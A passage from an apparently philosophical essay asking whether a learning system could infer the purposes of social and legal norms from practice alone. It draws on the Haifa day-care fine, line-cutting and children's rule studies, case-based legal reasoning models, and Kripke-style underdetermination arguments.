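The study's title gives the usual explanation, that parents had treated lateness as an imposition on the teacher but, once they could pay for it, treated the extra time as a service they were buying. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues call this explanation intuitively powerful in their replication, *Is a Fine Still a Price?* Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that a penalty may change what people know, since the contract it is added to is usually incomplete. Parents who had not known how a centre would respond to lateness may have concluded that a small fine was the worst they could expect. The arrival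 times do not show which of these happened, or whether both did.

A ten-shekel payment for collecting a child late fits two different norms. If the payment is a penalty, parents must not be late, and a parent who pays has still done something wrong, but if it is a price, parents may be late as long as they pay. A machine that collected children on a parent's behalf would have to be on time under the first norm, while under the second it could sensibly arrive late whenever the parent's time was worth more than ten shekels.

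To tell a penalty from a price, the learner has to look at how people treat those who pay, such as whether the teacher still frowns at a parent who has paid, or whether a parent who pays every day eventually gets a warning. The learner's conclusions also depend on when they observe the practice. Someone who first visited the Haifa centres after the fine was removed would have found many late parents and no fine, and might have concluded that nobody had ever minded lateness. The fine seems to have changed the norm, so one month's record was a poor guide to another's.

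The reasons people give for a fine can help show whether it is a penalty or a price. When a French city later fined late parents at its municipal day-care centres, lateness did not follow the Haifa pattern. The city had involved parents in a working group. It justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff, not by its financial cost, and set the amount according to the length of the delay and the parents' income. As a last resort, it could exclude the child. Any of these differences might explain the result. But a learner with access to what the city said about tired staff and exclusion would be unlikely to mistake the fine for the price of extra hours.

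People also take punishment as a sign of more than disapproval. In a psychology dissertation, *The Intuitive Jurisprudence of Punishment*, Bregant (2018) found that people may judge an act to be more harmful when they learn that it is punished. This habit would help a human newcomer guess at purposes, since many norms exist to prevent harm, but it would mislead her about a norm that prevents none. The observer adds this inference to the evidence, so a machine would have to learn to make it or its designers would have to build it in.

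A community may even impose the same sanction for different reasons. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of interacting software agents that would sanction trolls but ignore them when considering reform. It would also sanction some other disobedient agents, but log their disobedience as a sign that the norm might need changing. The design therefore separates monitoring behaviour from assessing the kind of disobedience. An observer who saw only the sanctions could not tell whether the community was confident about a norm or beginning to doubt it.

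### When people accept cutting in line

Experiments on exceptions give some idea of how much people draw from a norm beyond its wording. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues studied the rule against cutting in line. They recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about a line at a deli, bathroom or airport security checkpoint and said whether various people could skip it. There were 25 scenarios in all. In the deli, for example, one customer needed to replace a dropped soup spoon, one wanted a refill of tap water, one wanted to buy another soda, and one was diabetic and urgently needed sugar.

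The contrast between the water and the soda shows how exceptions might reveal a norm's purpose. Awad and colleagues point out that the two requests might delay the line equally, yet it seems fine to ask for the water and not for the soda. If the line existed only to keep delays short, people should judge the two requests alike. The difference makes sense if the line exists to decide who buys first, since the customer asking for water is not buying anything.

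But that hypothesis did not explain all the answers. The researchers noted whether each person wanted the line's main service, such as a purchase at the deli or a security check at the airport. If participants had followed the rule that only people who want the main service must wait, they would have unanimously accepted some scenarios and rejected the others. Instead, the share who accepted cutting in varied by degrees across scenarios. Awad and colleagues take this as evidence that people were not applying a simple rule. Because participants often disagreed about the same case, a machine trained on their answers would learn how likely people are to accept an exception, but would not always find a settled boundary.

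The participants also estimated how much better or worse off various people would be if someone cut in, on a scale from −50 to +50. One question was what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same. The answers to this question correlated most strongly with whether participants accepted the exception, which fits the earlier finding by Levine and colleagues that people ask themselves this. The benefit to the person cutting in had no detectable effect, which is surprising because several scenarios centered on somebody's urgent need.

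This kind of correlation is weaker evidence than it may look. The same people gave the estimates and the verdicts, so someone who disapproved of cutting in for a soda may have predicted bad consequences because they disapproved. Half the participants made the estimates first and half gave their verdicts first, and the order made no significant difference in any of the 25 scenarios. The researchers conjecture that people had thought about consequences before anyone asked. But the order would also make no difference if consequences played no part in their verdicts.

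Participants' verdicts about the airport also differed from those about the deli and the bathroom, and Awad and colleagues suggest that in some places people apply the rule without weighing the details. However, the comparison cannot show how much the place itself mattered, because the reasons for cutting in differed too. One airport passenger had a flight leaving in twenty minutes, and nobody at the deli had a comparable problem.

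The researchers turned their results into a model in which a verdict can depend directly on the situation or on estimates of how the people in it would fare. In the journal version of the paper, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) report that the model predicted participants' verdicts better than most standard machine-learning methods. They also argue that examples alone may not be enough, because a system that learns from correct decisions will go wrong when a genuine exception looks very different from anything in its training data. They propose having the system work out who would be better or worse off. Reading (b) allows this as long as the system is only predicting what people will say, but reading (c) excludes it because "better off" is an evaluation.

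Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) explain the same ability differently in *When rules are over-ruled*. They argue that people sometimes decide whether to break a rule by simulating a negotiation with the others involved and asking what they would all agree to. For example, it may be fine to take coffee from a colleague's desk if she would surely consent. If this is right, people judge new cases partly by using a procedure, and a learner could observe thousands of its results without discovering how to carry it out.

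### Children and the spirit of a rule

Bregant studied how children aged four to ten think about a rule's purpose, in experiments at a science museum. In one, 76 children heard about a teacher who let each child take home only four library books, because more would not fit in a backpack and the books might get lost or dirty. A boy, Timmy, took six, two of them for a friend who was ill. Half the children heard that he had brought an extra-large backpack that held all six.

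All 39 children who heard nothing about a larger backpack said that Timmy had broken the rule and should miss recess. Of the 37 who heard about the larger backpack, 34 said that he had broken the rule, but only one wanted him to miss recess. So even young children could see that Timmy had broken the wording of the rule without defeating its purpose. They mostly denied that he had done anything wrong, so in Austin's terms they accepted a justification rather than an excuse. An observer who recorded only that Timmy kept his recess could not have told which they had accepted.

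The children might have been responding to the likely outcome, since books in a larger backpack would probably stay clean. Bregant therefore told another 65 children that the books were unharmed, either by luck or because the backpack protected them. The difference between the groups remained.

A further version bears most directly on purpose, because Bregant changed only the teacher's reason for the rule and kept the rule and Timmy's conduct the same. Some of the 99 children heard that the limit kept books from getting lost or dirty, and others heard that it left enough books for everybody else. Every child given the first reason said that Timmy should miss recess. Only 4% of those given the second did, apparently because two of his books were going to another child anyway. Changing only a rule's purpose can thus reverse people's verdict on the same conduct.

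The effect was weaker with a different rule. Timmy's parents allowed him dessert only once a week, on dessert night, because dessert is unhealthy. He ate dessert at a friend's house the evening after dessert night. Of the children told that he had also eaten dessert on dessert night, 79% said he should get into trouble. When he had skipped it, and so still had only one dessert that week, 42% said so. Bregant suggests that children may have been less forgiving because Timmy was no longer helping a sick friend, and less certain because they did not know whether his parents' rule applied at someone else's house. The near-unanimous verdicts about the library books may therefore have depended on sympathy for the rule-breaker as well as on the rule's purpose.

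An adult stated the purpose aloud in every one of these experiments, so the results show that children use a purpose once they have it, but not that they can find one in the practice. Bregant acknowledges that real rules seldom come with such an explanation, and that nobody yet knows how children infer what a rule-maker intended, or whether they usually try. The defenders' argument relies on people having learned purposes from examples, corrections and excuses, which these experiments did not test.

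Bregant's study of 161 adults came closer to testing it. The participants read that residents of a city had complained that it was hard to park at a popular museum, especially with small children. The city then reserved spaces near the entrance of public buildings for residents who were pregnant, had limited mobility or had small children. A woman called Susan parked in one. In one version she was an able-bodied visitor from another town who came alone, in another she was a visitor with a toddler and a baby, and in a third she was a resident in early pregnancy who had no symptoms and could easily have walked. Participants could fine her up to $200.

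| Susan's situation | Average fine | Participants who chose no fine |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor from another town, alone | $116 | 5% |
| Visitor from another town, with a toddler and a baby | $60 | 36% |
| Resident in early pregnancy, without symptoms | $49 | 43% |

Adults were lenient when either the wording or the apparent purpose favoured Susan. But most still fined the mother with two small children, whom the reserved spaces might seem designed to help. Bregant meant the mother to break only the wording of the ordinance, but recognises that participants had to decide for themselves what the ordinance was for. Some may have thought it was meant to help parents, and others residents, whose complaints had led to it. The background they had read supports both views.

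## Deriving purposes from decided cases

The people Bregant asked about the parking ordinance had only one rule and a few lines of background. Courts leave a much fuller record because they decide similar disputes repeatedly and often publish their reasons. Researchers in AI and law, a field that builds computer models of legal reasoning, have tried to infer from such records which purposes take priority in the law. Their models are the most exact attempt to do what defenders of norm-following AI say is possible.

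### A fox, some ducks and a net full of fish

In 1993 Don Berman and Carole Hafner argued that existing models lacked something essential. Bench-Capon sets out their argument in *The Missing Link Revisited*. It uses three old cases that American law teachers often assign. In *Pierson v. Post*, the plaintiff was hunting a fox with hounds on open land when the defendant killed it and carried it off. The plaintiff lost because he had never possessed the fox. In *Keeble v. Hickeringill*, the plaintiff made his living by luring wild ducks to his pond, shooting them and selling them. The defendant maliciously fired guns to scare the ducks away, and the plaintiff won. In *Young v. Hitchens*, both men were commercial fishermen. The plaintiff had almost closed a net half a mile long when the defendant sped into the gap, spread his own net and caught the fish.

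Could someone who knew only *Pierson* and *Keeble* have predicted the decision in *Young*? The models compared cases by their factors, features that favour one side or the other. In *Young*, these give each side a precedent and a reason to set the other's aside. The defendant can cite *Pierson*, since neither plaintiff had caught the animal. The plaintiff can answer that he was earning a living, like the plaintiff in *Keeble*, who won without having caught the ducks. The defendant can then point out that the plaintiff in *Keeble* owned the pond, whereas nobody in *Young* owned the sea, and that his own motive was business competition rather than malice.

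Bench-Capon shows that a ruling for either fisherman in *Young* would have been logically consistent with both earlier decisions, so more ingenuity with the facts would not have helped. He assumes only that a side's argument gets stronger as it gains factors. *Keeble* establishes that earning a living on one's own land outweighs not having caught the animal. In *Young*, the plaintiff's argument was weaker than in *Keeble* because he was not on his own land, and the defendant's was stronger because he was earning a living too. *Keeble* therefore doesn't determine which side should win, and *Pierson* doesn't help because no factor there favoured the plaintiff.

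Berman and Hafner looked for the answer in the judges' opinions. The court in *Pierson* wanted certainty and public order, and feared endless quarrels if people could claim an animal merely by seeing or chasing it first. In *Keeble* the court wanted to encourage a trade that supplied the nation's markets. In *Young* the same fish would reach the market whichever man caught them, so that purpose favoured neither side. The need for certainty could then decide the case against the plaintiff, who had not caught the fish, and he did lose.

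### From decisions to an ordering of purposes

Bench-Capon and Sartor turned this reasoning into a formal procedure in *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values* (2003). Their "values" are the social ends that justify legal rules, so they are purposes in the sense used here. The procedure starts from a list of factors, each paired with the side it favours and the purpose that a ruling for that side would promote.

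| Factor | Side it favours | Purpose | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff had not caught the animal | Defendant | Less litigation | *Pierson*, *Keeble*, *Young* |
| Plaintiff was earning a living | Plaintiff | Productivity | *Keeble*, *Young* |
| Plaintiff was on his own land | Plaintiff | Enjoyment of property | *Keeble* |
| Defendant was earning a living | Defendant | Productivity | *Young* |

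A rule, in this model, connects one or more factors to a ruling for the side they favour. It promotes every purpose that its factors promote, but it can lose to another rule that applies to the same case. When two opposing rules apply and a court rules for one side, the decision is evidence that the court preferred that side's rule. Bench-Capon and Sartor then connect rules to purposes with an axiom. If V(r) is the set of purposes that rule r promotes, then

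r₁ is preferred to r₂ if and only if V(r₁) is preferred to V(r₂).

The axiom lets a learner apply what an old case taught to a new case with different facts. The learner infers a preference between rules from the old decision, converts it into a preference between purposes, and uses that to choose between the conflicting rules in the new case.

*Pierson* reveals no preference, since only one side had a factor in its favour. In *Keeble*, both sides did. If the plaintiff won because he was earning a living, then the court preferred productivity to less litigation. This ordering gives the wrong answer in *Young*, where the plaintiff was also earning a living but lost. The learner also has to count the defendant's livelihood. A ruling for the defendant then promotes both productivity and less litigation, while a ruling for the plaintiff promotes only productivity. If the two purposes together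 rank above productivity alone, the defendant wins.

No earlier case had established that last preference. Bench-Capon and Sartor call such preferences arbitrary, but they find this one plausible because achieving two good things is normally better than achieving only one of them. They don't make it a general principle, because two purposes can interfere with each other.

So even a complete ranking of single purposes does not settle every case, because a learner also needs a way to compare combinations of purposes. Bench-Capon and Sartor report that Henry Prakken suggested one in an early version of *An exercise in formalising teleological case-based reasoning* (2002). In effect, his rule sets aside the purposes that both combinations share, then prefers the combination with the most important purpose left. If property ranks above productivity and productivity above less litigation, a landowner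 wins against a poacher who has caught a saleable animal, because property outranks the other two purposes together. That result seems right for poaching, but Bench-Capon and Sartor doubt that one important purpose should always outweigh any number of lesser ones, and they know of no settled way to compare combinations.

### What decided the duck case

The ordering also depends on which factor a learner credits for the result in *Keeble*. The plaintiff in that case caught ducks for a living on his own land. Bench-Capon and Sartor describe one account in which his livelihood was enough and another in which he needed both factors. A third account, in which only the land mattered, also satisfies their definitions. All three fit the decisions in *Pierson*, *Keeble* and *Young*, but they would not all give the same result if he had worked on common land.

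| What decided *Keeble* | Preference revealed by *Keeble* | Further preference needed for *Young* | Who would win on common land |
|---|---|---|---|
| His livelihood | Productivity over less litigation | Productivity and less litigation together over productivity alone | Duck-catcher |
| His livelihood and his land together | Productivity and property together over less litigation | Less litigation over productivity | Man with the guns |
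| His land | Property over less litigation | None | Man with the guns |

The first two accounts rank productivity and less litigation in opposite orders. Bench-Capon and Sartor suggest choosing the account that explains the most cases, avoids contradiction, uses the fewest factors and relies least on arbitrary preferences. The account based on land alone does best by these standards. But according to Bench-Capon it is wrong, because the court's opinion makes it very clear that the trade was crucial, even though the facts alone might suggest that the land was.

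A learner who saw only facts and outcomes would therefore probably have picked the wrong purpose. Bench-Capon and Sartor allow for this problem, noting that leaving out a factor makes an account simpler but also easier to overturn, since somebody can later bring the factor back in. Whether to include it depends on whether earlier courts relied on it, and finding that out requires the full text of the decisions.

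This result helps the defenders more than it may seem to, because they count the reasons people give as part of the practice. But it also means they need those reasons. Most social norms have no written opinions that give reasons, although people do explain themselves when challenged.

### When the link between a rule and its purpose breaks

Bench-Capon and Sartor point out that linking a factor to a purpose involves two judgements, that the purpose is worth promoting and that ruling a certain way promotes it. The second is a question of fact, and the answer can change while the purpose stays the same. They give the example of a rule that protects hunters because hunting is productive. In a modern industrial country, hunting may get in the way of hikers and wildlife watchers and so cost hotels and guides more than it earns. A court that still cared about productivity might then have to rule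 against the hunter.

American courts faced a similar problem on a much larger scale with oil and gas. In *Westmoreland and Cambria Natural Gas Company v. De Witt* (1889), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania likened oil and gas to wild animals, because they too can leave a person's land without the owner's consent. Courts adopted the rule of capture, under which a landowner owned any oil or gas that came up through a well on his land, even if it had flowed there from beneath his neighbour's.

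Like the decision in *Pierson*, the rule of capture gave courts a clear test of ownership. But a neighbour's best protection was to drill quickly too, so landowners crowded their wells together and pumped as fast as they could. This used up the underground pressure that drives oil to the surface, and left oil in the ground that slower production could have recovered. State legislatures eventually passed laws against waste and limited the spacing and output of wells.

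The US Supreme Court upheld an early law of this kind in *Ohio Oil Company v. Indiana* (1900). It accepted that oil and gas resemble wild animals, but noted that only the owners of the land above a reservoir have a right to take what is in it, whereas the public may hunt wild animals. The state could therefore protect those owners from one another's waste.

A learner that had perfectly recovered the ordering of purposes in the wild-animal cases could still have made the same mistake as the courts. In *Keeble*, protecting the man who caught ducks for sale helped to supply the market. Rewarding whoever pumped first also brought oil to market, but it left other oil that nobody would ever recover. Correcting the mistake required knowledge of how reservoirs behave, which no one could have found in cases about foxes and ducks. It did not clearly require a new value, since the court in *Keeble*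 already cared about supplying the market. To that extent the episode supports the defenders, because needing facts from outside the practice to apply a purpose correctly is different from needing a separate value.

### Learning the weights from trade-secret cases

Three cases are enough to illustrate a procedure but not to test it. Chorley and Bench-Capon described the 2003 account as "entirely theoretical" and set out to investigate it empirically. They experimented with US cases about trade secrets, the valuable information that a business keeps from its competitors. They later built a program that searched possible combinations of rules and preferences for the one that best explained the cases.

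In *Modeling Purposive Legal Argumentation and Case Outcome Prediction Using Argument Schemes*, Grabmair (2016) replaced the ordering with numerical weights. His system uses 26 factors, 13 favouring each side, which experts had identified in the cases during earlier projects. Two of its four purposes protect the plaintiff's interests in property and in confidentiality, and the other two protect the public's interests in fair competition and in using information that is already public.

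In one of Grabmair's cases, which the defendant won, the plaintiff was the only maker of a product and had restricted access to information about it. The defendant had signed a non-disclosure agreement, but it did not specify what was confidential, and the plaintiff had revealed the information in a public forum. In Grabmair's scheme, the product's uniqueness strengthens the plaintiff's claim to a property interest, but the plaintiff gives up that interest by disclosing the information publicly.

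The system assigns a weight to each effect of a factor on a purpose. It starts with random weights, predicts the outcomes of the training cases, and then tries changing the weights. It keeps a change if the predictions are at least as accurate, and occasionally accepts a worse one so that it doesn't get stuck with weights that are only better than similar ones. It also builds arguments that compare a new case with precedents, and uses the weights to set its confidence in each argument. If its confidence in the plaintiff's claim exceeds one half, it predicts that the plaintiff will win.

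Grabmair used 121 cases in which each side had at least one factor in its favour. In one test, the system predicted each case after training on the other 120. In another, he divided the cases into five groups, and the system predicted each group after training on the other four. He compared the system with simpler methods, including naive Bayes, a standard statistical technique that here learned from factors and outcomes but not purposes.

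| Method | Accuracy, one case left out | Accuracy, five groups |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict that the plaintiff wins | 61.2% | 61.2% |
| Add up the learned weights on each side | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| Full system | 79.3% | 77.9% |
| Full system, citing only cases decided at least a year earlier | 84.3% | 82.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 84.3% | 85.1% |

The weights capture something about how courts decide these cases. But naive Bayes did as well as the best version of the system, or slightly better, without representing any purposes. So the system's accuracy is not evidence that courts pursue Grabmair's four purposes, or that the learned weights match the importance judges attach to them. He says he did not set out to prove his list correct. He claims instead that the system has the advantage of explaining its predictions with legal arguments, which naive Bayes cannot do.

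The exact figures should also be read with some caution. Earlier researchers had chosen the cases to cover a range of issues, so they are not a random sample, and Grabmair considered the collection too small for a meaningful significance test. Nine of the cases had also guided the system's development. *Predicting trade secret case outcomes using argument schemes* (Grabmair, 2017) describes the system's performance as competitive with common machine-learning models on a limited dataset, which seems fair.

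### Recovering the candidates

In Bench-Capon and Sartor's model, decisions supply preferences between purposes. The purposes, the factors and the links between the two belong to what they call the background, which researchers fill in before the procedure begins. Grabmair's system likewise learned its weights from cases, but he chose the purposes and decided which factors affected them. The newcomer in the library had also thought of three purposes before she started to revise their probabilities.

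Learning how a community ranks purposes is therefore different from learning which purposes to rank. The reply that practice already contains the purpose holds only if both can be learned from practice. If nobody had listed productivity as a candidate purpose for the wild-animal cases, the procedure could not have ranked it first, however many decisions it used. It would have attributed the result in *Keeble* to property, and nothing in its output would have shown that a purpose was missing.

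A learner that had to find the candidates for itself would probably find some of the missing pieces more easily than others. A decision can reveal a link between a factor and a purpose if the learner already knows how the purposes are ordered. Bench-Capon imagines a pond owner who sues a professional hunter for shooting ducks on the pond and selling them. The three real cases leave open whether owning a pond gives someone a property interest in the wild ducks on it. If property ranks highest and the pond owner wins, the learner can infer that it does.

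Factors are harder to derive, because facts do not come divided into them. Bench-Capon and Sartor describe a hunter's control over an animal as a scale that runs from no contact through seeing, starting, wounding and mortally wounding it to capture. From the same facts in *Pierson*, a researcher gets a factor for the defendant by asking whether the hunter had caught the fox, and a factor for the plaintiff by asking whether he had chased it. In an extended version of the model, the learner can choose its own cut-off on the scale, but researchers still provide the scale. Grabmair mentions that other researchers have explored inferring factors from the text of cases.

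The obvious source for the purposes themselves is what judges say. Bench-Capon took two purposes, certainty and economic benefit, from the opinions in the three cases. He found a third, the protection of property, only implicit there. He inferred it from the fact that the defendants had a case only because the plaintiffs had not yet caught the animals. A learner that collected only stated purposes would have needed a similar inference to find the third.

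It would also have found purposes that courts did not adopt. One judge in *Pierson* dissented because he thought fox hunting was useful enough for the law to encourage. The method can use such purposes, since it needs rival candidates before it can rank them. The dissent also shows that the researchers' list of factors was incomplete, because none of them favours the fox hunter.

A community's other rules can also suggest candidate purposes. Bench-Capon applies the idea to Hart's park. If a park keeps people off the grass, forbids ball games and requires dogs to be on leads, its rulemakers probably care more about relaxation or civic pride than about exercise, and one would expect them to count roller skates as vehicles. In a recreation ground where people play ball games, one would expect the opposite. This is a sensible way to read a rule, and its evidence comes only from the practice,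 but Bench-Capon supplied relaxation, exercise and civic pride from his own idea of what parks are for.

Bench-Capon and Sartor's model looks for the account that best explains the whole body of decisions, regardless of what the judges said. It therefore comes closer to finding the best justification for the decisions than the aim the judges professed. They leave the use of judges' opinions to future research, but suggest that a fuller model could also evaluate an account by how well it fits the judges' stated reasons. Such a model would need a rule for cases where the reasons and the outcomes support different purposes. Leibo and colleagues' worry that people often judge first and find reasons afterwards applies to judges too. A learner could partly allow for this by checking whether a purpose that judges announce in one case helps predict what they do in later ones.

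A language model could attempt the whole task by reading the opinions, proposing factors and purposes, and testing them against further decisions. This would satisfy reading (a), since no designer would supply the list. It would also satisfy reading (b) if the model only attributed purposes to the judges and didn't choose among them by its own view of which were worth having. But the model would recognise supplying the nation's markets as a purpose largely because it had read about trade, hunger and prices elsewhere. Much as a law student does, it would get its candidate purposes from a record of human life far larger than the practice it was studying.

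## The objection that many purposes fit the same practice

Even with a good list of candidate purposes, a learner may find that several of them fit everything the community has done. Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the available evidence fits two or more incompatible hypotheses equally well. For norms, the objection runs as follows:

1. A community has applied any norm only a finite number of times.
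2. For any finite set of applications, there are incompatible purposes that agree about all of them and disagree about some new case.
3. Nothing in the record favours one of these purposes over the others.
4. So whatever leads a learner to choose one of them comes from outside the record.

Critics of norm-following AI then add that what the learner brings from outside the record of practice is a view about which purposes are worth having, so it needs separate values after all. This claim needs its own argument, because the learner might instead bring something else, such as a preference for simple explanations or a tendency to react as people do.

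### Plus, quus and grue

The objection goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on rules in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), as the philosopher Saul Kripke read them in a book of 1982. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out Kripke's main example. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

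- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as plus. So to keep using "plus" as you did before, perhaps you should answer 5. Kripke admits that this suggestion is wild, but asks what fact about you makes it false. You might answer that you learned a general rule for adding, which settles every case in advance. But the sceptic can give the words of that rule a deviant meaning too.

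The same objection applies to a stated purpose. If a librarian explains the ban on phone calls by saying "we want quiet", the sceptic can suggest that she has always used "quiet" to mean silence until the end of next year and music after that.

Looking at what people are disposed to do does not help either. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 when asked for 19 + 19, and we want to say he means plus and has made a mistake. Similarly, a learner who knew only what library staff tend to do could not distinguish the library's norm from a mistake the staff regularly make.

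Kripke's sceptic poses a stronger challenge than the critics of norm-following AI need. She grants you full knowledge of your past behaviour and your mind, and asks whether any of it makes it true that you meant plus. A learner can assume that a norm has a purpose and ask only how to find out what it is. That problem is closer to one Nelson Goodman posed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing grue if it is green before some specified time and blue afterwards. Until that time, every emerald examined so far supports both "emeralds are grue" and "emeralds are green", but the two hypotheses predict different colours afterwards.

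*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies Kripke's argument to language models, which learn from a finite record of how people have used words. It treats this as a strong argument against the theory of meaning behind their training. But language models can add numbers they have not seen together, and they do not switch to answering 5, as quus would require. Something in their design or training must favour plus, even though the examples alone do not rule out quus.

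### Why sanctions do not remove the ambiguity

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the philosopher Robert Brandom criticised the view that a norm is just a regularity in what people do. He argued that any finite stretch of behaviour displays many regularities, and conduct that departs from one will conform to another, so something has to determine which regularity is the norm. Sanctions show a learner which conduct the community counts as correct, but Brandom argued that they do not solve this problem.

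Brandom argues that equating the norm with whatever people enforce does not solve the problem, because enforcing is also behaviour, and past sanctions fit many patterns too. For example, if staff have rebuked every caller so far, and nobody has called while every reader was wearing headphones, the staff have followed both the pattern "rebuke callers" and the pattern "rebuke callers unless every reader is wearing headphones". People can also punish someone who did nothing wrong, so a learner has to know which sanctions were correct, and that depends on what the norm requires.

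Brandom thinks that nobody can capture a community's norms by describing its practice in purely non-normative terms, but he does not conclude that norms are unreal. His view counts mainly against reading (c), on which the learner uses no evaluative content even in describing other people. Sanctions can still rule out a great many purposes, as they did in the reading room, though they cannot rule out every rival.

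### Purposes at different levels of generality

The same practice can fit several sensible purposes, stated at different levels of generality. The library might ban phone calls to keep the room quiet, to let readers concentrate, or to help people learn. All three fit a record in which staff rebuke callers and ignore silent texting. These purposes are harder to dismiss than one like "silence until the end of next year".

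Whether a new device should be allowed can depend on whether the ban is for quiet, concentration or learning. Suppose someone invents a machine whose soft hum helps people concentrate. If the ban is for quiet, the library should probably keep the machine out, but if it is for concentration, the library should welcome it. A tutoring device that whispers explanations might slightly distract the next reader while teaching its owner a great deal, so the aim of concentration counts against it, but the aim of learning may count in its favour.

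A general purpose can fit the record this well because it implies nothing about phone calls until we combine it with a belief about means. Staff who want people to learn, and who believe that people can learn only in silence, will behave exactly like staff who value silence for its own sake. The two groups may behave differently only when that belief turns out to be false, much as the rule of capture stopped serving its purpose once landowners raced to pump oil.

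Schauer lets an official stop at a rule's first justification, but the record may not show which justification comes first. Always choosing the narrowest purpose does not solve this problem, because the narrowest purpose of a ban on phone calls is to prevent phone calls, which gives no more guidance than the ban itself.

### What more evidence cannot change

Bayes' rule gives an exact statement of the problem. For two purposes A and B, and evidence E,

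P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

The left side is the ratio of the probabilities of A and B after the learner has seen the evidence. If the evidence is equally likely under A and B, the fraction in square brackets that contains E equals 1. The ratio on the left then stays equal to the ratio of the priors, however much evidence of this kind the learner collects.

By the end of the afternoon in the reading room, the probability of "quiet" was 0.78. But "quiet" could mean keeping the room silent or keeping noise from disturbing readers. If other readers have been present every time somebody made a call, each of these purposes makes everything the newcomer has seen exactly as likely as "quiet" did.

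Suppose the library now gives every reader perfect noise-cancelling headphones. A reader may not take a call if the purpose is a silent room, but may if the purpose is to keep readers undisturbed. Three newcomers who divided their original prior of 1/3 for quiet differently between these two purposes would believe the following.

| Prior ratio, silent room to undisturbed readers | Probabilities after one afternoon | Probabilities after ten similar afternoons |
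|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.39 and 0.39 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.59 and 0.20 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.20 and 0.59 | 0.25 and 0.75 |

After ten afternoons, the newcomers can almost rule out visual distraction and privacy as purposes. But they disagree about the headphones exactly as much as they did when they arrived.

This result depends on a strong condition, that both purposes make the record equally likely. Two purposes can both be consistent with a record while one makes it much more likely, and the evidence then favours that purpose. A different record might also break the tie. If staff had once ignored a call in an otherwise empty room, this would have been evidence that the norm's purpose was to keep readers undisturbed. Because the tie is specific to the record at a particular time, a learner can often look for evidence to break it by waiting for a useful case or asking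 about one.

Still, a learner that has to act before such a case arises must rely on its prior. Defenders should therefore accept step 4 of the objection, at least for some new cases. But they can dispute what the learner brings from outside, and whether it amounts to a set of values.

### Reactions that people share

Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to add 2 repeatedly, does well up to 1,000, and then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012. The pupil thinks he is doing the same thing as before. Wittgenstein compared him to someone who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip back towards the wrist. An explanation would help such a person only if he reacted to it as the rest of us do.

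*Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) summarises Wittgenstein's view that people learn to go on in the same way through examples, correction, habit and shared practices. Every interpretation of a rule could itself be interpreted in several ways, so the chain of interpretations has to end in something else. On Kripke's version, we say that someone means plus by "+" when her answers agree with the community's often enough, especially for simple sums. For example, we can buy five apples from a grocer because he and we are inclined to count in the same way.

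In "Wittgenstein on Following a Rule" (1984), John McDowell argued that the paradox arises only if understanding a rule always means interpreting it, an assumption he thought Kripke had mistakenly accepted. Someone who has learned English usually hears what a speaker means without working it out from the sounds. Similarly, a person with the right training understands a rule and applies it without first interpreting it. McDowell would therefore object to the critics' description of the record as a list of noises and movements. Such a list leaves out what the participants can see in one another's conduct, so it is not surprising that it fails to fix a norm.

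This may well be the right account of people who already belong to a practice, but it offers less to a newcomer who wants to know how to acquire the members' understanding. If training produces that understanding only in creatures who already react in certain ways, those reactions come from outside the record. The reply also works best where people react alike. Most of us respond to "add 2" the same way, but we might not respond alike to a reader who takes a call in a room full of people wearing headphones.

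Defenders can answer that a disposition to react is not a judgement of what is good. Looking where someone points, for example, does not require an opinion about whether the thing is worth looking at. But reactions to norms are often more like sympathy or indignation, which are much harder to separate from values. Two further questions are whether a machine can learn such reactions from human writing and whether it must have them itself to use them.

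### Reasons and the problem of induction

People also explain their norms. A librarian seems more likely to tell a caller that others are trying to read if she wants to keep readers undisturbed than if she cares about silence for its own sake. The likelihoods are then no longer equal, so her explanation can change the ratio. In the duck case, the judges' opinions provided this kind of evidence by showing that the plaintiff's trade had mattered as well as his land.

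A learner can also ask questions. Before any reader tries to take a call, the learner might describe the headphones to the staff and ask what they would say, and their answer would be part of the practice.

This reply answers much of the objection, but it does not eliminate every rival purpose. People give only finitely many reasons, and a learner must still work out how those reasons apply to particular cases. For instance, "others are trying to read" does not settle whether a reader is disturbed by seeing someone talk. The people a learner asks may also disagree, or give a hasty answer that they later take back. Reasons can still reduce the range of cases in which the remaining purposes would require different conduct, and this may be enough for a machine that works in a library.

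A more general reply is that if underdetermination prevented anyone from learning a norm's purpose, it would also prevent anyone from learning that emeralds are green, or that a medicine will work tomorrow as it did yesterday. Scientists also need something beyond the data to choose between hypotheses that fit the data equally well. We do not accuse chemists of bringing in separate values when they predict an experiment's result, so we need a special reason to accuse a learner of norms of doing so.

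I think this reply defeats the objection if it rests on logical possibility alone.

 Critics have to show that purposes differ from emeralds in some way that matters.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about inferring what people want, suggests one such difference. It compares general relativity with a theory in which tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could ever favour either theory, but a physicist can safely ignore this because both give the same predictions. Two accounts of what a person wants may also predict the same behaviour, yet a machine designed to satisfy those wants might act very differently depending on which account it used.

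Someone who drinks a lot of coffee may want the coffee, or may want to drink less but be unable to wake up without it. A machine can predict the next cup without distinguishing between these cases, but it has to distinguish between them to help the person.

### Whether simplicity is enough

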